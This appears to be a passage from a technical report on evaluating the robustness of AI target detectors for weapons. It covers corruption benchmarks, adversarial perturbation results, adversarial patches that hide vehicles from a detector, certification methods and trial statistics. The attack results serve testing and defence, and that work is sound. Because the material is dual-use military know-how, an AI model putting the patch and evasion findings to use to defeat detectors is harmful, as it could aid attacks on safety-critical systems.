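The simplest measure is the accuracy a model loses when its images get worse in ordinary ways. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's output for an image *x*, *y* the correct answer, and *c* a corruption such as haze. The loss is

Δ = P[*f*(*x*) = *y*] − E_c( P[*f*(*c*(*x*)) = *y*] )

where P is the share of images the model gets right and E_c is the average over all the corruptions. For detectors, mAP takes the place of P.

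In *REOBench*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) applied this measure in a digital test on DIOR, a collection of overhead images whose object classes include aircraft, ships and vehicles. They compared eight detectors that differed mainly in the pre-trained network that extracts features from the image. The detectors scored between 60 and 71 on clean images and lost an average of 5.5 to 8.5 points across twelve corruptions, each applied at five strengths. Haze lowered scores by 3 to 7 points and compression by 4 to 9. Changing the scale of the image, as a change of altitude would, lowered them by 11 to 17 points and was the most harmful corruption for seven of the eight detectors.

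Li and colleagues also report that larger networks lost more points in detection than smaller ones. But the larger networks started from higher scores, and both sizes lost about 9 per cent of their clean score, so this is weak evidence that size makes a detector more sensitive.

The loss depends heavily on which corruptions the testers choose and how strong they are. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, added artificial weather and lighting effects to overhead images of cars, and the score of their YOLOv3 detector, an older design, fell from 56 to 34. Some of the effects were severe, including darkening that could turn the image almost black. Averages also hide differences between corruptions. *AegisBench* (2026), which tests detectors that look for people from the air, reports that three detectors lost at most 11 per cent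 of their recall (the share of real people they found) in simulated rain and all of it in low light.

### The worst change within a set size

To measure the worst case, researchers have a search program look for the most harmful pattern, within a limit *ε* on how far any pixel may move. Accuracy under the worst change is

A(*ε*) = P[*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* for every *δ* with |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε*]

where *δ* is the change to the image and *δ*ᵢ its value at pixel *i*. No program can try every possible *δ*. It starts from the original image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that increases the model's error. If it fails to flip the output, a better search might still succeed, so the accuracy that testers report is an upper limit on the true worst case.

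*The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes two well-known early results in which slight alterations led image classifiers to label school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. The second error is closer to what a weapon reviewer fears, because the classifier mistook a harmless object for a weapon. Both are single cases, so they are little evidence of how often a detector would fail.

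*Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) provides better numbers, from digital tests of four detectors on three sets of street-level infrared images. The main attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/255, or eight brightness steps. On a set of 4,200 images of people, cars, buses, trucks and other objects, a detector called YOLO-v8 scored 81.6 on clean images and about 12 under each of three attacks of this size. DINO, a detector with a newer type of network, scored 86.9 on clean images and between 15 and 20 under the same attacks.

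The same experiment also tested random noise of roughly comparable size, with a standard deviation of 6, presumably in brightness steps. The noise reduced YOLO-v8's score from 81.6 to 51.7. As in the linear example, the random change did far less harm than the targeted one, but here its effect was not negligible.

Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested three models on MSTAR, a standard set of radar images of ten types of ground vehicle. The models are classifiers, which label a small image containing one target without having to find it first. They correctly labelled 92 to 98 per cent of clean test images, and 75 to 84 per cent under digital attacks with the same limit of 8/255. The model with the best clean accuracy fell from 97.6 to 75.7 per cent under attack, while another fell from 94.8 to 83.8 per cent, so a test team that chose between them on clean accuracy alone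 would pick the more sensitive one.

All three models were trained on attacked images as a defence, so the experiment cannot show how an undefended model would have done. On radar images of ships, the accuracy of the same designs fell only from 45–55 per cent to 39–42 per cent. The drop was small mainly because the models were so often wrong to begin with.

Radar images may be unusually easy to attack. According to *SRAW-Attack* (2026), they contain so little information about the target that models rely excessively on the background. A model may then identify a tank partly by the ground around it, and could label the tank differently when it moves to another field, even if nobody has tampered with the image.

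An attacker needs access to the image file to adjust every pixel, and with that access can usually do damage in simpler ways. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, considers attacks most likely to come through cyber access to a system's data, model or software. Worst-case accuracy is therefore more useful for diagnosing brittleness than for predicting what an enemy will do.

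### How often a random change flips the output

Worst-case accuracy gives no idea how probable the worst case is. A detector could have one harmful pattern for each image among billions of harmless ones. The third measure is the share of random small changes that flip the output:

*q*(*x*) = P_δ[*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*)]

Here testers draw *δ* at random from a stated distribution, for instance by shifting each pixel independently by up to *ε*. They make *N* altered copies, count the number of flips, *k*, and estimate *q* as *k*/*N*. Researchers call this probabilistic robustness, and *PRBench* (2025) is a benchmark for it.

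The result can depend almost entirely on the distribution of the random changes. In the linear model with 9,000 positive weights and 1,000 negative ones, the picture of a timber truck scores 0.8 below the threshold for "launcher". If every pixel independently goes up or down by 0.02, the score typically moves by 0.02. A flip would need a movement 40 times as large, so *q* is practically zero. If the whole picture instead brightens or darkens by a random amount of up to 0.02, the score changes by 80 times that amount. Any brightening of 0.01 or more then makes the model classify the truck as a launcher, which happens in a quarter of cases.

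Both distributions consist of changes too slight for most people to notice. A flip rate is therefore close to useless unless the testers report how they sampled the changes. For a weapon, they should also separate flips in which the detector relabels a harmless object as a target from the reverse.

### A radius within which the output cannot change

The measures so far rest on trying some changes and hoping that the rest are no worse. A certified radius is a distance within which no change at all can alter the output. The most widely used method for large networks is randomised smoothing. As *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) sets it out, the method turns any classifier *f* into a new one, *g*, which outputs the label that *f* gives most often when random noise covers the image:

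*g*(*x*) = the label *c* with the highest P[*f*(*x* + *η*) = *c*]

The noise *η* follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ* at every pixel. Let *p*₁ be the probability of the most common label and *p*₂ that of the runner-up. The radius, in the form given by *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply security, is

*R* = (*σ*/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

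Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With *σ* = 0.25, *p*₁ = 0.99 and *p*₂ = 0.01,

*R* = 0.125 × [2.326 − (−2.326)] ≈ 0.58

The formula can be explained geometrically. The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image, and *f* gives the winning label to 99 per cent of them. Changing the image moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, the boundary with the other label is flat and lies 2.33 standard deviations from the cloud's centre. The centre must then reach the boundary before half the copies get the other label. That distance is 2.33 × 0.25, which is again 0.58.

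The distance is Euclidean, which means it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at every pixel. If the change is spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, each may change by 0.58/100 = 0.0058 of the brightness range, or about one and a half brightness steps. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has about 1.2 million brightness values, and each may change by only about an eighth of a step. If the change is all in one pixel of a grey image, that pixel may change by 58 per cent of the brightness range, so the guarantee does not cover a single dead pixel that goes from white to black.

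The harmful shift in the linear example, 0.01 at each of 10,000 pixels, has a Euclidean size of 1.0, which is outside this radius. An attack that used the full 8/255 at every pixel of an MSTAR image would have a size of about 4, roughly seven times the radius. The smoothed model's output might stay the same after either change, but this would not be guaranteed.

The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model *g*, so a weapon that runs the original *f* gets no benefit from it. It guarantees that the label will stay the same, whether or not the label is right. If the model labels a timber truck as a launcher in 99 per cent of noisy copies, that wrong label has a certified radius of 0.58.

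Testers cannot know *p*₁ exactly either, so they estimate it from a sample of noisy copies and use a cautious lower bound. If every copy gets the same label, testers who want 99.9 per cent confidence can certify a radius of only 0.375 with 100 copies and about 0.80 with 10,000. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that certification usually takes tens of thousands of passes through the model for each image. One of the compact radar classifiers in *ARMOR* takes 0.44 milliseconds per image on a specialised chip. Ten thousand passes in sequence would take 4.4 seconds, a long time for a weapon closing on a moving vehicle.

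A test team can do this work in advance on stored photographs, but the guarantee then covers only those photographs and slight variations of them. To get a guarantee for a live camera frame, the weapon must calculate it in flight. Lin and colleagues replace much of the sampling with a formula and report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small computers of the kind a drone might carry. Their accuracy tests involved sorting everyday photographs into classes, which is easier than detecting objects in them.

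### Proofs about whole networks

A detector outputs a list of boxes with labels and scores, and a small change in the input can move a box, drop it or add another. *LipSSD* (2026) reviews attempts to certify such outputs. One method, median smoothing, takes the middle value of many noisy results and gives guarantees for both boxes and labels, but it is difficult to use where speed matters. Researchers have also proved bounds on how far a box can move when the detector detects only one object, but these proofs do not yet work for large detection models.

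Proofs of this kind are part of formal verification, which uses mathematics to check a property for every input in a region at once. In the linear model, if no pixel changes by more than 0.005, the score can rise by at most 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.5. The truck's score is 0.8 below the threshold, so no such change can make the model classify it as a launcher.

A deep network has switches between its layers that each pass a value on or block it. Each combination of settings gives a different linear formula, and 30 switches allow about a billion combinations. A verifier rules out most of them by calculating the range of values that can reach each switch, because a switch whose input is always positive has only one possible setting. With a larger network or a larger region of inputs, more switches could still take either setting.

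The Department of Defense's Guidebook reports that a tool called Neurify verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons in 2018. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still describes most formal verification as limited to models much smaller than those in practical use. The Guidebook also notes that most proofs assume exact real numbers, whereas computers round them, and many learned models use fairly coarse rounding. A proof with a very thin margin may therefore not hold for the software that runs.

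Designers can also build a network so that its sensitivity is easier to bound. If a score can never change by more than *L* times the Euclidean size of the change in the image, then *L* is a Lipschitz constant of the network. In the linear model *L* is 1, so the truck's gap of 0.8 gives it a certified radius of 0.8. In a deep network the bounds of the layers multiply. If each of twenty layers can make a change up to 1.5 times larger, the bound for the whole network is more than 3,000, and the same gap would give a certified radius of less than 0.0003. *LipSSD* puts layers that limit this growth into an otherwise standard detector. It tests whether the detector withstands attacks better in practice, but does not certify the result.

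Even a complete proof applies only to particular images. For example, a verifier can show that no tiny change to one photograph of a timber truck produces the label "launcher". But because it has no mathematical description of "every timber truck", it cannot prove what an approving official would most like to know, which is that the detector will never label a timber truck as a launcher.

### Mud, shadow and a new camera angle

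Measured pixel by pixel, real changes to a target are usually far larger than the changes in these experiments. A shadow that darkens a fifth of a 10,000-pixel image by 0.3 has a Euclidean size of 13.4, about 23 times the certified radius of 0.58. People hardly notice such a shadow, and it may not affect a good detector either. Li and colleagues found that sliding the whole picture sideways, which changes the brightness of very many pixels, lowered detectors' scores by at most 2 points. Pixel distance is therefore a poor guide to how difficult a change is for a detector, since a tiny change can do far more harm than a large one.

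Mud and shadow also have structure. Mud covers the lower part of a vehicle and hides its outline, and in infrared it may also change how warm the surface looks. A new camera angle can reveal surfaces, such as a roof, that adding noise to a side view cannot produce. *AegisBench* cites earlier work in which corruptions that followed a scene's three-dimensional shape exposed failures that flat image filters had missed. Other real changes come from the sensor, and the National Academies mention gradual dirt buildup and software updates as examples.

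Woo and Lee's study shows how much results can differ between digital and physical tests. They tested patterns designed to hide cars from the YOLOv3 detector, placed either on the roof or on the ground around the car. In the digital test, the roof pattern reduced the detector's score from 56 to 6, and the ground pattern reduced it to 7.5. Woo and Lee attribute the fall mainly to the design of the patterns. But a random pattern of the same size on the roof reduced the score to 20, a fall more than two-thirds as large as the designed roof pattern caused. Their other measure, the detector's confidence that an object is present, supports their explanation better. It fell by 73 per cent with the designed roof pattern and 29 per cent with the random one.

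The physical test used printed patterns and three cars, filmed from about 40 metres up beside a street and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. Woo and Lee cite a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues for these results. The measure was the detector's average confidence with the pattern divided by its average confidence without it, because nobody can film exactly the same scene both ways. In the street footage, this ratio was between 0.20 and 0.34 for roof patterns and 0.43 and 0.75 in the two trials with ground patterns, so the roof patterns reduced confidence more. In the digital test, the ground pattern had been more effective by the same kind of measure.

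Woo and Lee suggest that a roof pattern stays in place as the car moves, while a ground pattern works only if it lines up with the car in the image. This is plausible, but there were few trials. In the car park, the ratio for roof patterns ranged from 0.21 to 0.75, depending on the car and the light. A detector that normally gives a car a score of 0.9 would give it 0.19 at the low end of that range and 0.68 at the high end. With a threshold of 0.5, it would miss the car at the low end but still detect it at the high end.

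All these patterns were meant to hide vehicles. None of the physical trials tested the opposite error, in which the detector mistakes an ordinary object for a target.

### Mapping the conditions in which a detector fails

Since pixel distance is a poor guide, testers can measure sensitivity to conditions that are meaningful to a commander, such as range, viewing angle, sun height, haze and how much of the vehicle is hidden by trees. They then look for combinations of these conditions that make the detector unreliable. The Department of Defense describes one approach, by Mullins and colleagues (2017), which models how the system's performance depends on the scenario without examining its internals.

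Testers begin with a few hundred combinations of conditions spread over the whole space, produce images for each, usually by simulation, and score the detector. They fit a statistical model that predicts the score for untested combinations. They then produce images for combinations where the prediction is most uncertain or changes fastest, which tend to be at the edges of a region where the detector performs poorly, and refit the model after every round. This requires far fewer tests than a full grid, which would have 100,000 points with ten values for each of five conditions.

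The method works best for broad regions, such as every view from more than 60 degrees above the horizon. Suppose instead that a detector fails only in a patch covering 1 per cent of the range of sun heights and 1 per cent of the range of viewing angles. The patch takes up one ten-thousandth of the map, so the chance that any of 1,000 random points falls inside it is less than 10 per cent. If none does, the fitted model will show the whole area as safe.

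Brittleness also makes mapping harder, because images from the same point on the map may get different labels. Testers can make many slightly varied images at each point and record the share that fail, using the flip rate *q* from above. A map entry might then read "2 per cent of trucks labelled as launchers at this angle and range". Such an entry is only as accurate as the simulated images behind it, so testers still need real photographs from at least some points, including some that the map shows as safe. The Guidebook calls such approaches relatively complex to implement. Where they succeed, the map can inform adversarial tests of the whole weapon and the design of monitors that detect unreliable inputs.

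### Defences and what they cost

The best-studied defence is adversarial training. At every step of training, a program searches for the most harmful small change to each image, and the developers adjust the weights to reduce the error on the changed image:

minimise over *θ*: the average of max L(*f*_θ(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε*

*θ* is the model's weights and L is the training penalty for an error. The infrared experiment shows the effect of this on YOLO-v8. The experiment's newest method also uses the physical fact that some kinds of object consistently look warmer than others, and training takes account of how well the model's predictions match that order.

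| Training of YOLO-v8 | Clean images | Attack (8/255) | Blur | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.6 | 12.1 | 57.3 | 51.7 |
| Adversarial, 2019 method | 65.8 | 57.2 | 41.0 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial, 2024 method | 71.2 | 62.1 | 43.9 | 51.2 |
| 2024 method with heat information (2026) | 73.9 | 70.6 | 52.4 | 60.7 |

The defence works against the attack, but it lowers the detector's score on clean images. The newest version has reduced that loss to almost 8 points. Even this version made the detector worse on blurred images, and blur is much more common on a battlefield than an attack on the image file. The newest version beats ordinary training only if more than about 12 per cent of images are attacked, based on a rough weighted average of the clean and attacked scores.

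The best detector in the experiment was DINO with the same combination of methods. It scored 81.6 on clean images, compared with 86.9 after ordinary training. Under the attack that had lowered its score most, it improved from 9.8 to 65.9. This is a large gain, but a change that people would barely see still lowers the score by about 16 points. The main attacks in the tests were also of the same general kind and size as those in training, so the results overstate the strength of the defence and do not show that it would hold against larger changes or a printed pattern.

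Sensitivity can also return after training, when engineers shrink a model to fit a weapon's computer. Wickramasinghe and colleagues removed parts of one radar classifier to make it run about five times faster on a small chip. Its accuracy on unaltered inputs fell only from 97.5 to 97.2 per cent, but its accuracy under attack fell from 75.7 to 70.8 per cent. Testing it only on unaltered inputs would have missed most of the loss in accuracy.

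More varied training data helps a model handle the changes that the data contain. Whether it also protects against other changes depends on the task. *REOBench* found that models trained on image-caption pairs lost much less accuracy than models trained on images alone in scene classification, but about the same amount in object detection.

An ensemble combines several models in the hope that they make different mistakes. If three detectors each mislabel 10 per cent of trucks independently, a majority of them will be wrong about only 2.8 per cent. If they trained on the same pictures and share their errors, the figure stays near 10 per cent. Running three models also takes about three times the computing. *WiSE-OD* (2025) avoids the extra computing by blending the weights of two versions of an infrared detector into one model. With image compression, the two versions scored 44 and 56, and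 the best blend scored 63. Under one common type of noise, the two versions scored about 26 each and the best blend scored 36, which is still low for a weapon.

DARPA has funded research on such defences since February 2019, when it launched a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), as Amoroso and colleagues note. In December 2021 it publicly released several of the programme's resources, including a test platform called Armory and a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patterns in real places, called APRICOT. Outside teams can use these to repeat an attack on a defence that somebody else has proposed. The released resources contain no accuracy figures for the detectors in US weapons.

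## The Pentagon's 2025 testing guidebook and repeated trials

Testers may be unable to repeat a test exactly because they cannot recreate the input that reached the model. In the Guidebook, the Department of Defense calls this problem practical irreproducibility. Researchers in a laboratory can give a detector the same image file as often as they like, but when a test team flies an armed drone past a timber truck twice, the light, height and vibration differ slightly, so different pixels reach the detector. A brittle detector may then label the truck correctly on one flight and as a missile launcher on the next.

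The department cites sensitivity to small changes as one reason comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It says that measuring this sensitivity helps testers interpret a system that behaves differently across repeated trials. However, it largely leaves the statistics of those trials to the testers.

### Average performance and the gaps between test points

Most physical systems have a performance envelope, a range of conditions in which they work and their behaviour changes smoothly. Engineers usually know in advance where it will change abruptly. The Department of Defense gives the examples of an aircraft near the speed of sound and a voice link whose delay approaches 200 milliseconds. A learned model may instead fail intermittently throughout its range of use, and usually no theory predicts where. The department therefore advises testers to measure average and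 worst-case performance separately, probably by different methods.

To estimate the average, testers can use a designed experiment, choosing combinations of conditions so that a modest number of runs shows how much each condition matters. Suppose they want to know how the height of the sun affects the share of trucks that a detector labels as launchers. They fly with the sun at 20, 30 and 40 degrees, measure error rates of 2, 4 and 6 per cent, and so estimate 3 per cent at 25 degrees. Such an estimate is usually close for the range of a gun or the thrust of an engine. But the detector might mislabel 60 per cent of trucks between 25.0 and 25.3 degrees, because the load's shadow then resembles a launch rail. The data would not reveal the problem, because no flight took place in that band.

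Designed experiments rely on performance changing continuously between the tested points, and on the scatter at those points limiting how wrong the estimates in between can be. Learned models often don't meet these conditions, so the method tends to make them look more predictable than they are. More flights at 20, 30 and 40 degrees would only measure the same three points more precisely.

Random test points avoid fixed gaps but still miss small regions. If failures fill 0.1 per cent of the test space, each random point has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing them, and the chance that 50 points all miss is

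0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

Testers would need about 3,000 test points for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. A region this small can still matter a great deal, because it may make up a larger share of actual use than of the test space. If the weapon usually attacks at the same time of day, the sun could be in the band where failures occur on most missions.

Covering arrays, another standard method, include every pair of values from different conditions in at least one test. Ten conditions with four possible values each have more than a million combinations, but a few dozen tests can cover every pair. The tests may still miss a failure that occurs only when haze, a low sun and a wet road are all present.

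Real weapons face many more conditions than these. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025), a companion volume, lists weather, terrain, bystanders, enemy actions and friendly forces among the conditions that vary. It puts the number of possible combinations in the billions to trillions, and notes that sensitivity to small changes makes adequate coverage even harder.

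### Searching for the worst case

The Department of Defense recommends search-based adversarial testing, in which the result of each test determines the next one, to find failures "lurking between the design points". A program might start with a simulated picture of the truck that scores 0.31 for "launcher". It tries small changes to the sun, the haze and the camera angle, keeps whichever raises the score most, perhaps to 0.38, and repeats the process from that picture until the score exceeds the threshold of 0.5. The search uses scores because pass-or-fail results would record 0.31 and 0.38 as equally successful and wouldn't show which picture was closer to a failure.

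This works best if the score rises gradually on the way to the failure. If the failure is an isolated spot among low scores, the program has no rise to follow and may do little better than chance. Testers can improve the odds by starting from many different pictures, but a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists.

A search also doesn't measure how often a weapon will fail. If 12 of the 200 pictures in a search get the wrong label, that does not mean the weapon will fail 6 per cent of the time in use, because the program was searching for pictures that cause errors. Testers would have to estimate how often the weapon will meet conditions like those in the 12 pictures. The search is valuable because it identifies those conditions, which a commander may then be able to avoid.

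A detector with a lower average error rate can still have a higher error rate in its worst conditions. One might mislabel 1 per cent of trucks overall but 40 per cent of those on wet roads, while another mislabels 2 per cent overall and never more than 5 per cent in any tested condition. The second is probably the safer choice for a weapon that will operate in the rain. The department warns that developers who optimise average performance can make the extreme errors worse. They can also train a model to avoid extreme errors if they accept a somewhat higher average error rate.

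Government testers can't always run such searches on the model itself, since some contracts give them access only to the complete system. Proprietary concerns had already turned several systems into black boxes for testers, according to *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. Porter and colleagues argue that testers who don't know how a system reaches its decisions cannot infer how it will behave in scenarios they have not tried.

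### When the "same" trial gives different results

Suppose a team flies the drone past a parked timber truck 20 times, on the same route with the same settings. The software rejects the truck as a target on 17 flights and accepts it on three. The team could report a failure rate of 15 per cent, but would not yet know what to fix. The cause could be a small change in the pixels, randomness in the software, a change in the surroundings or something an operator did.

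The most useful evidence is a recording of the model's exact input, which is the grid of numbers the detector receives after other software has cropped and scaled the picture. Ordinary compressed video is a poor substitute because compression changes the pixels. Uncompressed colour video at 640 by 640 pixels and 30 frames a second takes up about 133 gigabytes an hour, which is easy to store on a test range but harder on a small drone. The team also needs the model version, the settings, the time of each frame, the outputs and the operator's commands. Porter and colleagues recommend building such recording into the system from the start, so that testers can also collect data from exercises and real missions.

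With the recording, the team can run a frame from a failed flight through the same model on the same computer several times. If the label is "launcher" every time, that frame is enough to cause the error without any randomness in the software. If the label varies, the software is contributing. A trained detector normally performs a fixed calculation, but a computer may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, and because it rounds at each step, the order can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Such a difference could change a label only if the score were almost exactly at the threshold. Timing can have larger effects, such as when a busy processor skips frames. To reproduce timing effects, the team has to replay the whole recording at its original speed.

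If the replayed label is stable, the next step is to compare the failed frame with a similar one from a successful flight. Perhaps the drone was half a metre lower and the picture a little brighter. Testers can brighten the successful frame, then shift it, and see which change flips the label. They can also make 1,000 slightly altered copies of the failed frame. If 400 of them get the wrong label, the failure covers a broad range of similar images, which the drone is likely to encounter again. If only two do, the failure is nearly isolated, which makes it harder to find and to describe to a commander.

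The Department of Defense describes a technique called metamorphic testing, which does not require testers to label every altered copy of an image by hand. Testers check only whether the output changes as it should. A slight brightening should not change the label of any object, so a changed label is an error even if nobody has recorded what the object is. However, a model can pass this check if it mislabels a truck as a launcher in every copy.

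Pixels also differ between flights because the surroundings change. If all three failures occurred in the ten afternoon flights, the lower sun might be responsible. But if one crew flew in the morning and another in the afternoon, the team cannot tell from the results whether the light or the crew made the difference. The timing could also be a coincidence, since three failures scattered at random over 20 flights would all fall in the afternoon about one time in ten. The team could have avoided confusing the effects of light and crew by having each crew fly in both the morning and the afternoon.

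In a semi-autonomous version, the team can test for differences between operators by showing several of them the same recorded display for the first time. If some select the truck and others decline, the cause is the operators' judgement or the way the display presents the label. The team can't repeat the test with the same operator, who would remember the first showing.

A wrong label is only one possible cause of a wrong attack. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, distinguish faults in perception, in reasoning and in the choice of action, and argue that testers need to see the system's internal states to tell them apart. The drone's detector might label the truck correctly while the engagement logic attaches an old "launcher" label to the truck's position. The team would miss this fault if it recorded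 only the camera frames and the final decision.

Replay stops being valid once the model's output would have changed the drone's path. If a corrected detector would have rejected the truck at frame 40 and the drone would have turned away, the recording from frame 41 onwards shows a view the drone would never have had. To test what happens after that point, testers need a new flight or a simulation that responds to the drone's actions.

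### What a series without failures proves

If no trial fails, the true failure rate could still be well above zero. With a failure rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound, at 95 per cent confidence, is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

So 300 trials without a failure put an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the failure rate. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At ten flights a day, 300 trials would take a month and 30,000 would take more than eight years. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and the team would need about 470 trials in all, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

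The formula requires independent trials, and repeats of one scenario are not independent. A team might run 20 scenarios 15 times each. The 15 runs share a road, a truck and a background, so the last of them adds less information than the first run of a new scenario would. Statisticians describe this with a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if repeats are no more alike than runs of different scenarios and 1 if they always give the same result. With *m* runs of each scenario, a common approximation for the number of independent trials that the series is worth is

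total trials / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

For a correlation of 0.5, this is 300/(1 + 14 × 0.5) = 37.5, or about 38 trials, and the upper bound rises to about 8 per cent.

| Assumed correlation | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 125 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 38 | 8% |
| 1 | 20 | 14% |

When no trial fails, the results can't show which row applies. Testers estimate the correlation by comparing how much outcomes vary within scenarios and between them, but 300 successes don't vary, so testers have to assume a value, perhaps based on similar systems. The detector's scores may help them estimate it, since the scores vary even when the labels are all the same.

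The approximation is also rough. It is nearly right if a few scenarios fail about half the time and the others never fail. A standard alternative, with scenario failure rates that follow a beta distribution, gives a bound of about 4.5 per cent for the same correlation of 0.5.

A team that wants a low bound should therefore use its flights to test many different scenarios. Repeated trials help identify what kind of failure the system has. Fifteen failures in 300 trials is a 5 per cent failure rate whether they all occur in one scenario or in 15 different ones, but clustered failures suggest one bad condition and scattered failures suggest more widespread brittleness.

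Even with independent trials, the bound holds only for the mix of conditions the testers sampled. Three hundred flights over desert roads without a failure give no bound for a wet road through a forest. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, argue that the right mix for autonomous systems is likely to be unknown, even without an enemy who tries to change it.

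Sparrow and colleagues also warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way. Spreading the 300 flights over ten drones would reveal differences between cameras or airframes, but would still test only one detector. In combat, ten drones that saw the same truck might all attack it.

### How low the failure rate has to be

Industries that build dangerous equipment have long set targets for failure rates, and *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares those targets with the error rates of image classifiers. The targets come from safety integrity levels, which require lower failure rates where a failure would do more harm. In IEC 61508, a standard used in many industries, the targets for equipment in occasional use range from one failure in ten uses to one in 10,000. Aviation targets range from one failure in 1,000 hours to one in a billion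 hours.

The best classifiers of 2020 ranked the right label first for somewhat under 90 per cent of the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures, and in their top five for more than 95 per cent. Lohn put the failure rates at more than one in 100 uses, which meets only the lowest level for occasional use. The classifiers fall much further short of the levels for continuous use. A system that classifies ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so one error in 1,000 hours is one in 36 million images, an accuracy of 0.99999997.

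This comparison probably overstates the gap for a whole weapon. A wrong label in one frame need not lead to an attack, and successive frames are too alike to count as 36,000 separate chances to fail. Lohn notes that designers can also build a reliable system from less reliable parts if the parts fail independently. In another respect, the comparison understates the gap, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, and a battlefield would be less familiar. Lohn also acknowledges that some safety standards warn against treating software errors like random hardware failures.

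Lohn tested five networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs degraded in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and covering part of the picture, at ten strengths each. Accuracy mostly fell gradually as the degradation increased. All five networks were less accurate when many small patches covered the picture than when one large patch of the same total area did. Lohn concluded that AI was less brittle than people often claimed.

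That conclusion is compatible with the Guidebook because Lohn used "brittle" for a system that works well within certain limits and breaks down as soon as it leaves them. Average accuracy can decline smoothly even if each photograph's label flips abruptly. If ten more of the 1,000 photographs flip at every step, accuracy falls one percentage point per step, and the curve does not show how suddenly each label changed.

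Lohn's figures are for classifiers from 2020. In the *ARMOR* experiments of 2026, which used military sensor data, radar classifiers still mislabelled 2 to 8 per cent of unaltered images, although training them against attacks may have reduced their accuracy. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, calls for an independent test set that developers never see. The set must include examples from outside the training distribution, as Lohn had urged. The manual does not yet apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, or to generative AI.

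### Simulation and its validation

Few programmes could afford 30,000 live flights, so most trials must be simulated. The Department of Defense's companion volume on autonomy describes simulations that run faster than real time and can examine a system over trillions of scenarios. If each scenario took one second of processor time, a trillion would occupy 10,000 processors for about three years. The department treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement for it.

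Testers control every pixel in a simulation, so they can repeat a trial exactly. If the software is deterministic, an exact repeat gives the same result, so 15 runs of a scenario with identical settings count as one trial. To learn more, testers have to vary the sunlight, the route or the simulated sensor noise.

The main difficulty is validation, or showing that the simulation is close enough to reality for its purpose. A detector may respond to features that people ignore, such as a faint regularity in the way a computer draws metal, so a simulated truck that looks perfect to a person may be much easier or harder for the detector to recognise than a real one. The Department of Defense also mentions errors in the timing of sensor inputs, and warns that live tests usually cover only a small part of the conditions of interest. The usual methods cannot validate the simulation where live data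 are missing and behaviour may be highly nonlinear. For a brittle model, this may include many of the conditions in which testers most need simulation.

Comparing failure counts is a weak way to check a simulation against live flights. Suppose 3 of 20 live flights fail, and so do 15 per cent of the simulated ones. The live result is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3 to 38 per cent, so a simulation that was wrong by a factor of two would probably pass the same check.

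Testers can learn more from each flight by rebuilding it in simulation and comparing the detector's scores on the real and simulated frames. The Department of Defense recommends checking the variability of results as well as the mean. If a truck scores 0.3 on average in both sets of frames, but the real scores range from 0.1 to 0.6 and the simulated ones from 0.25 to 0.35, the simulation won't reproduce any of the false detections that occur at a threshold of 0.5.

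The most realistic simulation runs the weapon's actual software on its intended processor, and the Department of Defense warns in the Guidebook that any other kind may miss important failures. To run one, the government needs the rights to the software and people who can keep it working as it changes. To limit the cost, testers can search widely with a fast, crude simulation, check the suspicious cases in a detailed one, and fly live tests of some cases where the two give different results.

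*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) proposes a framework for combining such evidence, using enemy target detection as its example. It notes that contractors, developmental testers and operational testers test with different objectives and levels of realism, which makes their results hard to combine. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that a module's technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. A good detector score in simulation is therefore only part of the evidence about whether the complete weapon will attack the right targets.

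### Retesting after retraining

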